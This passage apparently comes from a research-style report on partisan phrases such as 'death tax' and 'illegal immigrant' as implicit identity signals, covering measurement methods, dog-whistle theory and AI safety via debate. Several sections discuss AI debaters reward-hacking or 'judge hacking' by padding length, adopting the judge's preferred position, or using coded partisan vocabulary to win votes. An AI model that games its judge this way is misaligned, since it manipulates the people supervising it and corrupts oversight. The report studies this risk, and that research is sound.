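# Partisan Vocabulary and Coded Language as Implicit Identity Signals

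## What partisan phrases are, and how they could matter in an AI debate

The estate tax is a US federal tax on property that passes from a dead person to their heirs. Few families pay it. Around 2001 it applied to estates above $675,000, at rates from 37 to 55 percent, and reached only the wealthiest 2 percent of Americans, according to *Meet Mr. Death*, The American Prospect's profile of one of the tax's opponents. A July 2025 law set the exemption at $15 million for deaths in 2026, according to the IRS's *Frequently asked questions on estate taxes*. Democrats mostly call the tax the "estate tax" and Republicans often call it the "death tax", so the name a speaker uses gives listeners a clue to the speaker's politics.

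Political scientists, economists and linguists have studied these word choices for decades. AI safety researchers now have a reason to care about them too, because an AI system that learns to win arguments might also learn to sound like someone on the judge's political side.

### How "death tax" spread

The phrase "death tax" is much older than the fight over it. Barry Popik's *Death Tax (estate tax)*, an entry on a website about word histories, cites a Salt Lake Tribune article from May 1892 that predicted England would adopt a "graduated death tax". People long used the phrase loosely for any tax due when someone dies.

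Two lobbyists have a claim to starting the modern, hostile use of "death tax." Jim Martin, founder of the 60 Plus Association, a conservative group for older people, says he coined it in 1993. Business Insider's *Republicans say 'death tax' while Democrats say 'estate tax'* instead describes how Jack Faris, head of a small-business lobby, took up the phrase by 1996 after hearing people complain that the tax felt like a tax on death. Both offices fined staff a dollar for saying "estate tax," and the fines in Faris's office went into a pizza fund.

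Frank Luntz, the Republican pollster usually credited with coining "death tax", wrote in a 2005 Los Angeles Times op-ed, *The Lexicon of Political Clout*, that he did not invent the phrase but could fairly be blamed for making it popular. His polling had suggested that it angered voters more than "estate tax" or "inheritance tax" did. He put it into the Contract with America, the Republican programme of the mid-1990s, and advised the party in a memo: "If you want to kill the estate tax, call it a death tax."

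It is hard to say how much the name contributed to what followed. The House of Representatives voted for repeal in 2000 and again in 2001, and Congress then legislated a phase-out. At the Brookings briefing *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (2005), Michael Graetz and Ian Shapiro, two Yale professors who wrote a history of the campaign, described a patient coalition of business owners, some very sympathetic witnesses and almost no organised opposition, as well as the vocabulary. Shapiro said the name moved mass opinion only slightly but was "hugely important for activist opinion" because it suited the activists' sense of a moral mission.

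Luntz said he wanted to reach swing voters with no party, but his phrase, "death tax", became a sign of party affiliation. When Senators Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders debated the tax on CNN in 2017, Cruz never said "estate tax", and Business Insider observed that the choice of name had long indicated a politician's side. The sign is not perfectly reliable, since President Trump had used both names in a single sentence a week earlier.

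### The basic terms

"Death tax" is a *partisan phrase*, a word or phrase that one party's speakers use markedly more often than the other's. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, classed it as strongly Republican and "estate tax" as strongly Democratic. The two are also *contested terms*, rival names for roughly the same thing, each associated with one political side. A common score for a partisan phrase is its *log odds*, the logarithm of the ratio between the two parties' rates of use. Equal use gives a score of zero. In base two, a phrase that Republicans use eight times as often as Democrats scores 3, and one that Democrats use eight times as often as Republicans scores −3.

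An *identity signal* is anything in a message that indicates which group the sender belongs to, whether or not the sender intends it. An *explicit identity claim*, such as "as a Republican", states the membership directly. Ordinary vocabulary can also signal membership without such a claim. In *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019) define partisanship in Congress by how easily an observer could infer a member's party from a single utterance.

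A reader's *in-group* is the people they consider on their side, and their *out-group* is the people on the other side. An *overt signal* is one that both groups recognise, as "death tax" has become. A *covert signal* is one that the in-group recognises more readily than the out-group. *Coded language*, or a *dog whistle*, carries an extra message for one audience while sounding ordinary to others. For example, a campaign speech might include a line from a hymn that churchgoers recognise but other listeners take as plain English.

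### Content, frame and speaker

Replacing "estate tax" with "death tax" can change what a sentence asserts, how the issue looks, and who seems to be talking. People often confuse these three effects, which is much of the reason the evidence is hard to interpret.

"Death tax" and "estate tax" refer to the same provision of law, so a call to repeal the death tax has the same content, or assertion, as a call to repeal the estate tax. People still argue over whether "death tax", the newer name, is accurate. Luntz defended it by saying that he pays sales tax when there is a sale and income tax when he earns income, so a tax triggered by death is a death tax. *Dishonest Tax Rhetoric, Part 3 of 3* (2007), a post on the legal blog Dorf on Law, answered that "sales tax" and "income tax" name the amounts from which the government computes the tax, while death is only the occasion for the estate tax.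 A reader who takes "death tax" literally may also conclude that every death is taxed, which is false.

A *framing effect* is a change in how readers judge an issue because the wording stresses a different aspect of it. In *Let Them Eat Words*, the linguist Deborah Tannen (2003) explained that "estate tax" suggests a large amount of money, while "death tax" refers to something that happens to everyone. Even a reader who knows exactly who pays the tax may respond differently to the two names because of these associations.

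An *identity effect* occurs when wording changes how readers judge a message by changing their belief about who is speaking. For example, a reader sees the phrase "death tax", assumes the writer is a Republican, and trusts the rest of the argument more or less as a result, even if the rest has nothing to do with taxes.

If "death tax" works as a frame, it should push readers of both parties towards repeal, whereas if it works as an identity signal, it should make Republicans like the speaker more and Democrats like the speaker less. But a difference between the parties wouldn't prove that the phrase is a signal, because a frame can also appeal more to one party's values than to the other's. A better test is to have someone say "death tax" while arguing to *keep* the tax. The frame would then hurt the speaker's case, so if the phrase still helped the speaker with Republican readers, that would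 suggest they had taken the speaker for one of their own.

The strands are much harder to separate with immigration. *Media Slant is Contagious* (2022) lists *illegal alien* and *death tax* among the most partisan two-word phrases in newspapers from 2005 to 2008. In 2013 the Associated Press, whose stylebook many newsrooms follow, tried to find wording it could defend. It dropped "illegal immigrant" and kept "illegal" for actions only, as Paul Colford announced in *'Illegal immigrant' no more*. It had already rejected "undocumented" as imprecise, with some reason, since a person can have many documents but lack the one that permits residence. Under the new entry, which Common Dreams quoted in *AP finally agrees no human being illegal* (2013), writers were to specify where possible how someone had entered the country illegally and from where.

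When the Associated Press dropped the term "illegal immigrant", opponents of illegal immigration feared that softer language would quietly shift the policy debate, according to Lake Tahoe News' *AP revises policy on use of illegal in reference to immigrants* (2013). On the other side, the American Immigration Council complained in *The Associated Press Stylebook Drops "Illegal Immigrant"* that the AP's reasoning ignored the term's legal inaccuracy and the fact that nearly half of Latinos find it offensive.

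"Illegal" and "undocumented" differ in what they assert (a breach of the law or a lack of papers), what they draw attention to, and what they suggest about the writer's politics. If an experiment swaps one for the other and opinions change, it cannot show which of these differences caused the change. There may also be no neutral third term to use as a baseline.

### AI safety via debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes setting two AI systems against each other so that people can supervise systems whose work they are unable to check. Both systems receive the same question. Each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, meaning that one system can win only if the other loses.

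The paper's example is a debate about where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds better because it is warmer, but the first system points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate raises the passport problem, so the judge does not have to think of it unaided.

The scheme depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues call central and think experiments can test: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If it holds, honesty is the winning strategy and a weak judge can supervise strong systems. They also offer an analogy from complexity theory, in which a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) computations can settle any question in PSPACE by watching two perfect players. PSPACE very probably contains problems far harder than any the judge could solve alone.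 But the judge in the theorem is an algorithm with no party loyalties. Irving and colleagues were less sure about human judges, and asked whether people might believe whatever they want to hear.

In the original proposal, the two systems pick their own answers and may agree. Many later experiments assign each system an answer, usually one right and one wrong. In those experiments, a *debater* is an AI system arguing for its assigned answer, and the *judge* is the person or model that decides which debater is right.

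The verdict can also serve as a training reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model this way on mathematics problems. The model wrote a solution, then criticised it in a second role, and a weaker judge model voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, *r*, and the critic's was 1 − *r*, so six votes out of eight gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. This training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever won votes.

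The results mostly favoured debate. Without a critic, the model soon learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers, and the critic largely prevented that. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that unless designers restrict the players, debate training probably leads to *judge hacking*, meaning exploitation of the judge's errors.

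A judge may favour an argument for its length, and could also favour it for its vocabulary. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) shifted human judges' verdicts by changing how one side argued. Irving and Askell (2019) had warned in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a system might learn to phrase policy arguments in coded racial language because people find them more convincing that way. The system could do this without intending to deceive, because if it learns only from human verdicts, it may not learn any standard of truth apart from the answers people prefer.

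Partisan wording also gets past the main safeguard in a debate, which is the opponent's ability to point out false claims. If an AI debater writes "as a Republican", its opponent can say that this is false, but if it writes "death tax" instead, it hasn't claimed to belong to any party, so the opponent has no lie to refute.

### Questions without an answer key

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) uses claims that fact-checkers had already examined. Like mathematics problems, these claims have correct answers. Whether Congress should repeal the estate tax has no such answer, though parts of the question do. For example, Civic Media's *The "Death Tax"* (2026), a page from an advocacy group that defends the tax, cites government data showing that 87 farm estates nationwide owed it in 2022. A debater could use that number against a speech about family farms,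 but two judges who both accept it may still disagree about whether the state should tax inheritance at all.

At that point the judge has nothing left to check, so cues about the speaker can have more influence. Relying on these cues is sometimes reasonable. When evidence can't settle a moral question, a voter may sensibly ask whether an adviser shares their values, and the adviser's party is a fair clue to that. But party is a bad clue when the adviser is an AI arguing for whichever answer it was assigned.

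The lack of an answer key also makes judge hacking harder to detect. Kenton and colleagues could detect it because they compared the judge's verdicts with the correct answers and saw agreement fall. Nobody can make that comparison on a question of value, so a win by vocabulary looks the same as a win by argument.

However, judges may be hard to sway. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on moral dilemmas and other subjective questions. Their AI judge picked the same side of a given question about 85 percent of the time, across different pairs of debaters, and they suspect that its prior beliefs largely determined its choices. If human judges' views are as fixed, cues of any kind would have little effect on them, and the danger would be mainly with undecided judges.

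### Five conditions

A debater can gain votes through coded wording only if all of the following conditions hold, so strong evidence for one does not make up for the failure of another.

1. *Some words separate the groups.* If Republicans and Democrats talked alike, no phrase would carry information about membership. The words must also fit the question under debate, since "death tax" is of little use in an argument about zoning.

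2. *Readers treat those words as evidence about the speaker.* A statistical program may find thousands of partisan phrases that no ordinary reader would notice.

3. *That inference changes trust or verdicts.* A judge might recognise a Republican turn of phrase and still decide on the argument.

4. *A model can choose the words that suit a given judge.* A wrong guess about the judge could cost votes, and before a mixed pool of judges the gains and losses may cancel. When Carro and colleagues described the judge to their debaters, the models often switched to the position that the judge would like. Choosing a position is a cruder move than finding the right vocabulary for an assigned one, so this is suggestive at most.

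5. *The effect survives an opponent, a judge who knows the speaker is a machine, and attempts to remove it.* The opponent can adopt the same phrase or draw attention to it. A judge who knows that no party member wrote the text may discount the cue, or may decide that the machine leans that way. As for removal, an editor can replace "death tax" with the name in the statute, but "illegal immigrant" has no replacement that both sides accept as neutral.

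## Speeches and news: measuring which words belong to which party

Researchers usually look for partisan phrases in the *Congressional Record*, a nearly verbatim transcript of debate in the US Congress. It is enormous, goes back to the nineteenth century, and every speaker in it has a party label. A program can easily count how often each party uses each phrase and keep the phrases with the widest gaps, but it is harder to tell which gaps are real and which are due to chance.

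### Scoring newspapers by their likeness to Congress

Gentzkow and Shapiro used the *Record* to measure the political slant of newspapers. In the final 2010 version of their study, they counted the two- and three-word phrases that members of Congress spoke in 2005. They first dropped very common words and trimmed the rest to their stems, so "tax cut" and "tax cuts" counted as one phrase. Republicans said "death tax" 365 times that year and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times.

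To pick a manageable number of phrases out of millions, Gentzkow and Shapiro ranked them by Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which grows with both the size of the gap between the parties and the amount of evidence for it. Ranking by the ratio of Republican to Democratic uses would have put a phrase that one Republican said once and no Democrat said at the top, because its ratio is infinite. When a phrase is rare and the two parties speak about the same amount, the chi-squared statistic is roughly (*r* − *d*)² / (*r* + *d*), where *r* and *d* are the Republican and Democratic counts. On this formula, "death tax" scores about 272 and a phrase used only once scores 1. After removing phrases that rarely appear in newspaper headlines, such as "yield the remainder of my time", they kept the top 500 of each length.

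Next, for each of the 1,000 phrases, they estimated how its share of a member's speech changed with George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in the member's constituency, which they used as a measure of its politics. They then found the level of Republicanism that best fitted each newspaper's use of all the phrases together. This score estimates how Republican a newspaper's district would be if the newspaper were a member of Congress.

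They scored 433 daily papers this way. The Washington Post used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", while the more conservative Washington Times used it 1.3 times as often. Both papers used the Democrats' term more often, so the Times's leaning is visible only when its ratio is compared with the Post's.

The scores are noisy. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied the method to members of Congress, whose politics they already knew, the correlation between score and ideology was 0.61, so ideology accounted for about 37 percent of the variation and noise for the rest. The correlation between the newspapers' scores and readers' ratings of them was 0.40.

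The list of phrases also mixes contested terms with everyday terms and names. The contested terms include "personal accounts" (Republican) and "private accounts" (Democratic), both used for President Bush's plan to change Social Security, the state pension. A 2005 memo by Frank Luntz, the pollster who popularised "death tax", had told Republicans never to say "private accounts". But "natural gas" and "Grand Ole Opry" also came out as Republican phrases, and "credit card" and "Rosa Parks" as Democratic ones. "Senate Republicans" was a Democratic phrase, presumably because politicians often criticise the other party.

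One newspaper, the Chicago Defender, had to be left out because it fell more than 13 standard deviations from the average. This was largely because it so often used "African American", a strongly Democratic phrase in Congress. The Defender is a Black newspaper, and it uses the phrase for the people it writes about. The same words can be good evidence of party in one setting and almost none in another. This matters when researchers apply congressional phrase lists elsewhere, as *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) does with text written by language models.

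### Log odds

The odds of a word are the number of times it appears in a text divided by the number of all other words in the text. *Fighting words*, a teaching text on these methods, takes its example from "The Princess and the Pea", where "and" makes up 14 of the 382 words. Its odds are 14 to 368, or about 0.038. To compare two parties, an analyst divides one party's odds by the other's and takes the logarithm. Any one political phrase makes up such a small share of all speech that its odds nearly equal its rate of use, so the analyst can use the ratio of the rates instead.

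If the two parties spoke about the same amount in 2005, "death tax" has base-two log odds of 3.4 and "estate tax" has −2.1. Like raw ratios, log odds can be extreme by luck when a phrase is used only a handful of times.

### Guessing a party from one phrase

Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy wanted a single number for how differently the parties talk that they could track over time. They used speeches from 1873 to 2016, in which members of Congress spoke 508,352 distinct two-word phrases a total of 287 million times.

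Their measure imagines an observer who knows exactly how often each party uses every phrase. The observer starts with an even guess about a speaker's party and hears one phrase. Let *r* be the probability that a Republican's next phrase is this one, and *d* the same probability for a Democrat. By Bayes' rule, the observer's belief that the speaker is a Republican becomes

*p* = *r* / (*r* + *d*)

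Partisanship is the belief that the observer can expect to place on the speaker's true party:

partisanship = ½ Σ *r* · *p* + ½ Σ *d* · (1 − *p*)

where Σ adds up over all the phrases in the vocabulary. If the parties talk identically, the result is 0.5. If they share no phrases at all, it is 1.

Suppose members could say only "death tax" or "estate tax", and used them in the proportions of 2005. A Republican would choose "death tax" 89 percent of the time and a Democrat 15 percent. An observer who heard "death tax" would be 85 percent sure that the speaker was a Republican, and one who heard "estate tax" would be 88 percent sure that the speaker was a Democrat. Partisanship is the average probability that the observer assigns to the speaker's actual party, which here is 0.77. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy sometimes describe it as the probability of guessing the party correctly, which is slightly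 imprecise, because an observer who always guessed the likelier party would be right 87 percent of the time.

### Rare phrases and false partisanship

Two parties with identical habits can look completely different in raw phrase counts. If every member drew phrases at random from the same list, and the list were so long that no phrase ever came up twice, each phrase in the transcript would have exactly one speaker, either a Republican or a Democrat. An analyst who took the counts at face value would conclude that every phrase belonged wholly to one party, and would estimate the probability of identifying a speaker's party from a single phrase as 1 when it is actually 0.5.

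This is finite-sample bias. Real transcripts are less extreme, but many phrases occur only a few times, so the error is still huge. It also varies with how much members speak in a given Congress, so it can create false trends. The face-value estimate made the parties' language look far more partisan in the distant past than it was, and made the recent rise look minor. Dropping the rarest 99 percent of phrases did not remove the bias.

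Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy offer two corrections. The simpler one, the *leave-out estimator*, scores each speaker's phrases using only what other people said. In the imaginary case, a phrase with only one speaker drops out because there is no other speech to score it with. If two different speakers each used the phrase once, the second speaker's party would be random and unrelated to the first's. Knowing the first speaker's party wouldn't help the observer guess the second's, so the estimate would fall to about 0.5, the correct value.

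Their preferred correction is a *penalised estimator*. It fits a model in which every phrase has a party effect, and adds a penalty for each effect that differs from zero. A phrase gets a party label only if the evidence is strong enough to outweigh the penalty. The model also controls for state, region, chamber, gender and whether the speaker's party holds the majority, so that a Southern phrase isn't mistaken for a Republican one.

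The best reason to trust the newer figures is a test in which the researchers shuffled the party labels at random and reran the analysis. With meaningless labels, a sound method should return 0.5 in every year. Both corrected estimates stayed close to 0.5. The face-value estimate was far from 0.5 and rose and fell much as it had with the real labels, so it had mostly reflected noise. An earlier index by Jensen and colleagues, which had shown speech to be as polarised in the past as today, failed a similar test.

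### From 1873 to the present

One phrase out of half a million usually reveals very little, so Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy also calculated how much the observer would learn from a minute of speech, or about 33 phrases. In 1873–75, hearing a minute of speech raised the probability the observer assigned to the speaker's true party from 50 to 54 percent on average. That figure had risen to only 57 percent by 1989–90, but it reached 73 percent by 2007–09.

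The jump came around the 1994 election, when Republicans won the House of Representatives on the Contract with America. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy suspect that deliberate work on language caused it, though they can't prove this. Both parties had set up groups to coordinate what members said, such as the Republican "Theme Team", which was supposed to develop phrases for the whole party. Live television coverage of Congress probably made a good phrase more valuable, but it began in the House in 1979, too early to explain the jump.

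The rise came mostly from how the parties talk about a given subject, and less from which subjects they choose. This gives some support to the idea that wording alone can signal identity, which matters in a debate because debaters usually can't choose the topic. The biggest increases were in immigration, crime and religion. But the growth was concentrated in a small minority of very partisan phrases, and most of the vocabulary barely changed.

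The table shows estimated uses per 100,000 phrases for some of the most partisan phrases in two Congresses. The last column gives *p* for an observer with an even prior.

| Phrase | Years | Republicans | Democrats | Log odds (base 2) | Belief that speaker is Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tax increase | 2007–08 | 87 | 20 | 2.1 | 81% |
| illegal immigrant, illegal immigration | 2007–08 | 34 | 7 | 2.3 | 83% |
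| oil company | 2007–08 | 20 | 65 | −1.7 | 24% |
| American people | 2007–08 | 230 | 278 | −0.3 | 45% |
| American people | 2015–16 | 327 | 205 | 0.7 | 61% |
| climate change | 2015–16 | 23 | 94 | −2.0 | 20% |
| gun violence | 2015–16 | 3 | 74 | −4.6 | 4% |

The phrase "American people" shifted from one party to the other in eight years. "Minimum wage" was among the most Republican phrases of 1987–88 and later became a Democratic one. Lists of partisan phrases therefore go out of date, and a speaker who relies on an old list may signal the wrong party.

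The words are also more closely tied to a member's party than to how conservative the member is. Across all members, the correlation between Republican-sounding speech and conservative voting was 0.54, but it fell to 0.13 once Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy controlled for party.

*Gaining Insights on U.S. Senate Speeches* (Hofmarcher, Adhikari and Grün, 2022) reports a similar pattern, using a model that is not given party labels to analyse 614,613 Senate speeches from 1981 to 2017. The model sorts the vocabulary into 25 topics and gives each senator a position on a single scale. That position raises or lowers the rate at which the senator uses particular phrases within a topic. The scale does not have to match party, and in the 1980s it hardly did. The average Republican and the average Democrat moved rapidly apart in the early 1990s, and the gap peaked around 2010 before shrinking slightly.

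The published version, *Revisiting Group Differences in High‐Dimensional Choices* (Hofmarcher, Vavra and colleagues, 2025), calls this a replication "in the wide sense". Its speeches come from the same database that Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy used, so the agreement shows that the trend doesn't depend on their particular model, but it can't rule out a problem in the data.

Both series end by 2017. *Politics of Feelings* (2026) covers 1.77 million speeches up to 2024, but it measures emotion. *Frankly Speaking* (2026) comes closest to an update. It follows 16 terms in congressional communication over a 16-year period that includes 2024, and found that Republicans used "illegal" seven times as often as Democrats.

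*Frankly Speaking* also examined the words that appear near a given word. By 2022, Republicans were using "trust" near words like "weaponized" and "federal bureaucrats", while Democrats used it in phrases such as "blind trust" and "ethical standards". Counting "trust" alone would miss this difference, so phrase counts probably understate how much a listener could learn from a whole sentence.

### How phrases add up

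Weak clues can combine into a strong one. Suppose Republicans use a certain phrase three times as often as Democrats. An observer who starts at even odds and hears the phrase moves to odds of 3 to 1, or a 75 percent probability, that the speaker is a Republican. If a second phrase has the same ratio and is independent of the first, the odds become 9 to 1, or 90 percent. In base-2 log odds, each phrase adds about 1.6.

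Ten independent phrases, each only 1.25 times as common among Republicans, also bring the observer to 90 percent, even though none of them would sound Republican on its own. If an AI debater could signal partisanship this way, its opponent would have no particular word to object to.

But real phrases are not independent. In 2007–08, "outer continental" and "continental shelf" were both about four times as common among Republicans. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94 percent, that the speaker is a Republican. In most cases, though, the speaker has simply said "outer continental shelf" in an argument about offshore drilling, and the odds are closer to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. Repetition creates the same problem. So does a party memo that recommends several phrases, because a member who has adopted one has probably adopted the others.

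Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy acknowledge that their model ignores these links. Their figure of 73 percent comes from simulated speeches in which each phrase is drawn independently, whereas a real minute of speech tends to stay on one subject, so the figure is probably too high. But their tests suggest that the penalised estimator errs on the low side, so the net error is hard to guess.

### A debate where speakers mixed the names

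On 16 April 2015 the House debated a bill to repeal the estate tax. The first speaker, Nebraska Republican Adrian Smith, said he rose "in support of repealing the estate tax", and in the next sentence called it "this death tax". *Stylistic Variation and Stancetaking in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Ochsner, 2018), an article in an undergraduate research journal, counted the uses of each name across all 25 speeches.

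Republicans said "death tax" 34 times and "estate tax" 4 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 12 times and "estate tax" 27 times. Ochsner reports that a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times, but the test treats every use as separate evidence, and some speakers used the same name many times. Stronger evidence is that 15 of the 20 members who used either name used only one.

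Exceptions like Smith show that counting words misses what a speaker is arguing for. When members in this debate chose between the two names, Republicans were 2.9 times as likely as Democrats to say "death tax," and Democrats were 6.6 times as likely as Republicans to say "estate tax." Applying those ratios to Smith's first two sentences gives a 69 percent chance that he was a Democrat. But he was asking Congress to repeal the tax, so anyone listening would have taken him for a Republican.

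Two Democrats account for 10 of their party's 12 uses of "death tax". Mike Thompson of California said it four times to criticize the phrase, calling it "partisan jargon" and insisting that no such tax existed. A program that only counts words would record those as four signs of a Republican. Sanford Bishop of Georgia used the phrase in earnest six times. He co-sponsored the bill and called the death tax "downright un-American", though he also said "estate tax" five times. Ochsner thinks Bishop mixed the names to present himself as a moderate, which is possible, but eleven uses by one man are too few to establish it.

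Bishop was also the only speaker who disagreed with their party about the tax. For everyone else, the counts can't show whether "death tax" marked the speaker as a Republican or only as an opponent of the tax. A judge in an AI debate would face the same ambiguity, since a debater told to argue for repeal would have a reason to say "death tax" whether or not it was trying to sound Republican.

### Television news

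Phrases from Congress are a poor guide to how partisans talk on television. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) studied 408,464 news episodes that six American stations broadcast between 2013 and early 2025. They split the transcripts into segments of about 800 words and had an AI model, GPT-4o, rate segments from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). Three research assistants independently rated 250 segments, and the model's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with theirs.

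They then tried the older method, training a model on the 1,000 most partisan two-word phrases in congressional speech. Its predictions correlated strongly (0.85) with the ideology of members left out of its training data, but only weakly (0.225) with the human ratings of the 250 television segments.

Vocabulary still matters on television. Dutta and colleagues also tested the method of Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, this time comparing the words in each cable segment with those in broadcast news, and the results had a correlation of 0.82 with the human ratings. The most likely explanation is that Congress and television both have partisan vocabularies but not the same ones, so a speaker who wanted to sound like a Fox News host would learn the wrong words from the *Congressional Record*.

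Dutta and colleagues' main finding concerns eight rhetorical habits, including criticism of each party's views, support for each party's views, and blame for each party's politicians. A simple linear model that used only which of these habits a segment contained explained 73 percent of the variance in the partisanship scores, while a neural network that used the full text explained 80 percent. Support for Republican views moved a segment's score 17 points to the right, and support for Democratic views moved it 10 points to the left. Inflammatory language, with the other habits held constant, moved it by about one point.

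Some of that success is a product of the method, because the eight habits came from GPT-4o's own explanations of its scores and GPT-4o also labelled which segments had them. When Dutta and colleagues used human labels, the six habits of praise, criticism and blame kept their direction, which gives the result some support. But these six are largely about what a speaker says, so a program that detects praise for Republicans is detecting an opinion rather than coded language.

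The study suggests that a debater could use one side's vocabulary and still not sound like that side, because the balance of praise and criticism also matters. Fox News supported Republican views in about 70 percent of its segments and criticised Democratic ones in 62 percent. MSNBC criticised Republican views more often than it supported Democratic ones (53 percent versus 39 percent).

### An observer with perfect knowledge

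Unlike any real reader, the observer in these calculations knows exactly how often each party uses each of more than half a million phrases. Some of the phrases, such as "death tax", are famous, but few voters would recognise "outer continental shelf" as a Republican phrase or "Puerto Rico" as a Democratic one, though both were among the most partisan of their time. Members of Congress also have staff and consultants to help them choose words, so ordinary Republicans and Democrats may differ less in the language they use. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy did not study the effects of partisan language, and experiments are needed to find out what people can guess from single words.

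The newspaper study contains some indirect evidence about readers. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that papers whose language resembled that of congressional Republicans sold relatively better in the more Republican postcodes of the same city. Readers may have been responding to the vocabulary, but a paper that uses "death tax" probably also differs in which stories it runs and whom it quotes, and sales figures can't show which of these differences mattered to readers.

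## Theories of coded language: how a word can signal identity without stating it

Philosophers and linguists have tried to explain how the same words can signal a speaker's identity to some listeners while seeming ordinary to others. They disagree about whether the words have a hidden meaning and whether the speaker has to intend the signal. Both questions matter when the speaker is a machine, which may have no intentions and belongs to no party.

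George W. Bush's repeated public statements that he opposed the Dred Scott decision are a good test case for theories of coded language. In that 1857 ruling, the Supreme Court held that no black person, free or enslaved, could be a US citizen. The statements baffled many listeners, who took it for granted that any modern politician opposes slavery. But opponents of abortion often compare Dred Scott with Roe v. Wade, the 1973 decision that established a right to abortion. Some cite Dred Scott as an earlier terrible ruling that had to be undone, and others argue that both rulings denied someone's personhood. Abortion opponents therefore understood Bush to be promising to oppose Roe.

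### Saul: who notices and who intends

Saul (2018), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, sorts dog whistles by whether the target audience is aware of the extra message and whether the speaker means to send it. She calls one *overt* if the target audience consciously picks up the message, and *covert* if it influences people without their noticing. Bush's remark is overt in her scheme, because abortion opponents knew what they were hearing. It is still covert in the sense used for identity signals, because the in-group recognised it more readily than others did.

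Saul suggests two ways the remark might have worked. It may have reminded insiders of familiar arguments, as an old film reference in a children's cartoon amuses the parents. Or insiders may have reasoned that Bush must have been telling them something else, since everybody opposes Dred Scott and the case had nothing to do with the question he was answering.

Saul's examples of covert dog whistles are mostly racial appeals, such as talk of "inner city" crime, which she thinks make listeners' existing racial attitudes influence how they judge an issue without their realising it. If she is right, pointing out such a dog whistle should weaken it, because many listeners would reject the appeal once they noticed it. Pointing out the Dred Scott message would have had little effect on abortion opponents, who had already understood it, though it would have alerted everyone else. *A Simple Theory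 of Overt and Covert Dogwhistles* (2023) accepts Saul's distinction between the two kinds but rejects her explanation of it.

People can also dog-whistle by accident. Saul imagines a left-wing candidate whose opponent keeps condemning Dred Scott. The candidate is puzzled, worries about seeming soft on slavery, and starts condemning the decision too. Abortion opponents conclude that the candidate agrees with them, just as they did with Bush, but this candidate isn't one of them and never meant to send the signal.

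An AI debater could also use dog whistles unintentionally. Saul defines an unintentional dog whistle as the unwitting use of words that would be a dog whistle if used on purpose, with the same effect on the audience. This definition covers a model that repeats a phrase it picked up from partisan writing, whether or not the model has intentions. The definition fits less well if training leads a model to a code that no person has ever used deliberately.

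### Khoo: no hidden meaning, only inferences

Khoo (2017) argues in *Code words in political discourse* that coded words don't have a secret second meaning, although the phrase "coded language" suggests they do. "Funny" can mean humorous or strange, so it makes sense to describe someone as a funny man who is not humorous. If "inner city" could also mean "poor and African American", it should make sense to call someone an inner-city pastor even though he lives and works in the suburbs, but that sounds like a mistake.

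Khoo also rejects the idea that the hidden message is a built-in assumption. Someone who says "John stopped smoking" assumes that John used to smoke, and would contradict themselves by adding that he never smoked. But a speaker can say without contradiction that food stamps help many inner-city families, most of whom are white.

Dred Scott passes the same test. A politician who said "I oppose Dred Scott and I support Roe v. Wade" might surprise some people, but the sentence is perfectly consistent. So opposition to abortion isn't part of what the words mean. On Khoo's account, the listener supplies it in three steps:

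1. Bush says that he opposes Dred Scott.
2. The listener already believes that politicians who bring up Dred Scott oppose abortion.
3. The listener infers that Bush opposes abortion.

A listener who lacks the belief in step 2 infers nothing, which is why the remark went past so many people.

The belief in step 2 is about the people who say certain words. In Khoo's main examples, the belief is about the topic being discussed, such as who lives in inner cities. But he also discusses "wonder-working power", a hymn phrase that Bush used in a State of the Union speech. A listener who recognises the phrase may infer that the speaker is a Christian, just as people infer from an accent that someone comes from the American South.

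A word can signal identity only if listeners have a belief about who uses it. This helps explain how two names for one thing can send different signals. For example, listeners' beliefs about who says "death tax" instead of "estate tax" can explain why "death tax" sounds Republican, which their beliefs about the tax itself can't easily do.

This account doesn't depend on what the speaker intends, so a machine can trigger the inference as easily as a politician. But the inference should break down easily once the judge knows that the speaker is a machine. Drivers don't conclude that a navigation system with a Southern accent grew up in Georgia, and a judge who knows that software wrote "death tax" has a similar reason not to conclude that a Republican wrote it.

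That protection is much weaker if coded words work by association, bringing to mind a group and the listener's feelings about it without any reasoning. Khoo thinks the evidence can't yet rule this out. He proposes an experiment in which a politician mentions "inner city" only to complain that colleagues use it to scare voters. If the phrase works by association, it should still stir up racial attitudes, even though the politician has said nothing about inner-city residents from which listeners could draw an inference.

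In an AI debate, a judge might know that no Republican wrote the text and still like it more because it sounds familiar. An opponent who objected to the coded phrase could even strengthen this effect by quoting it.

### Henderson and McCready: presenting a persona

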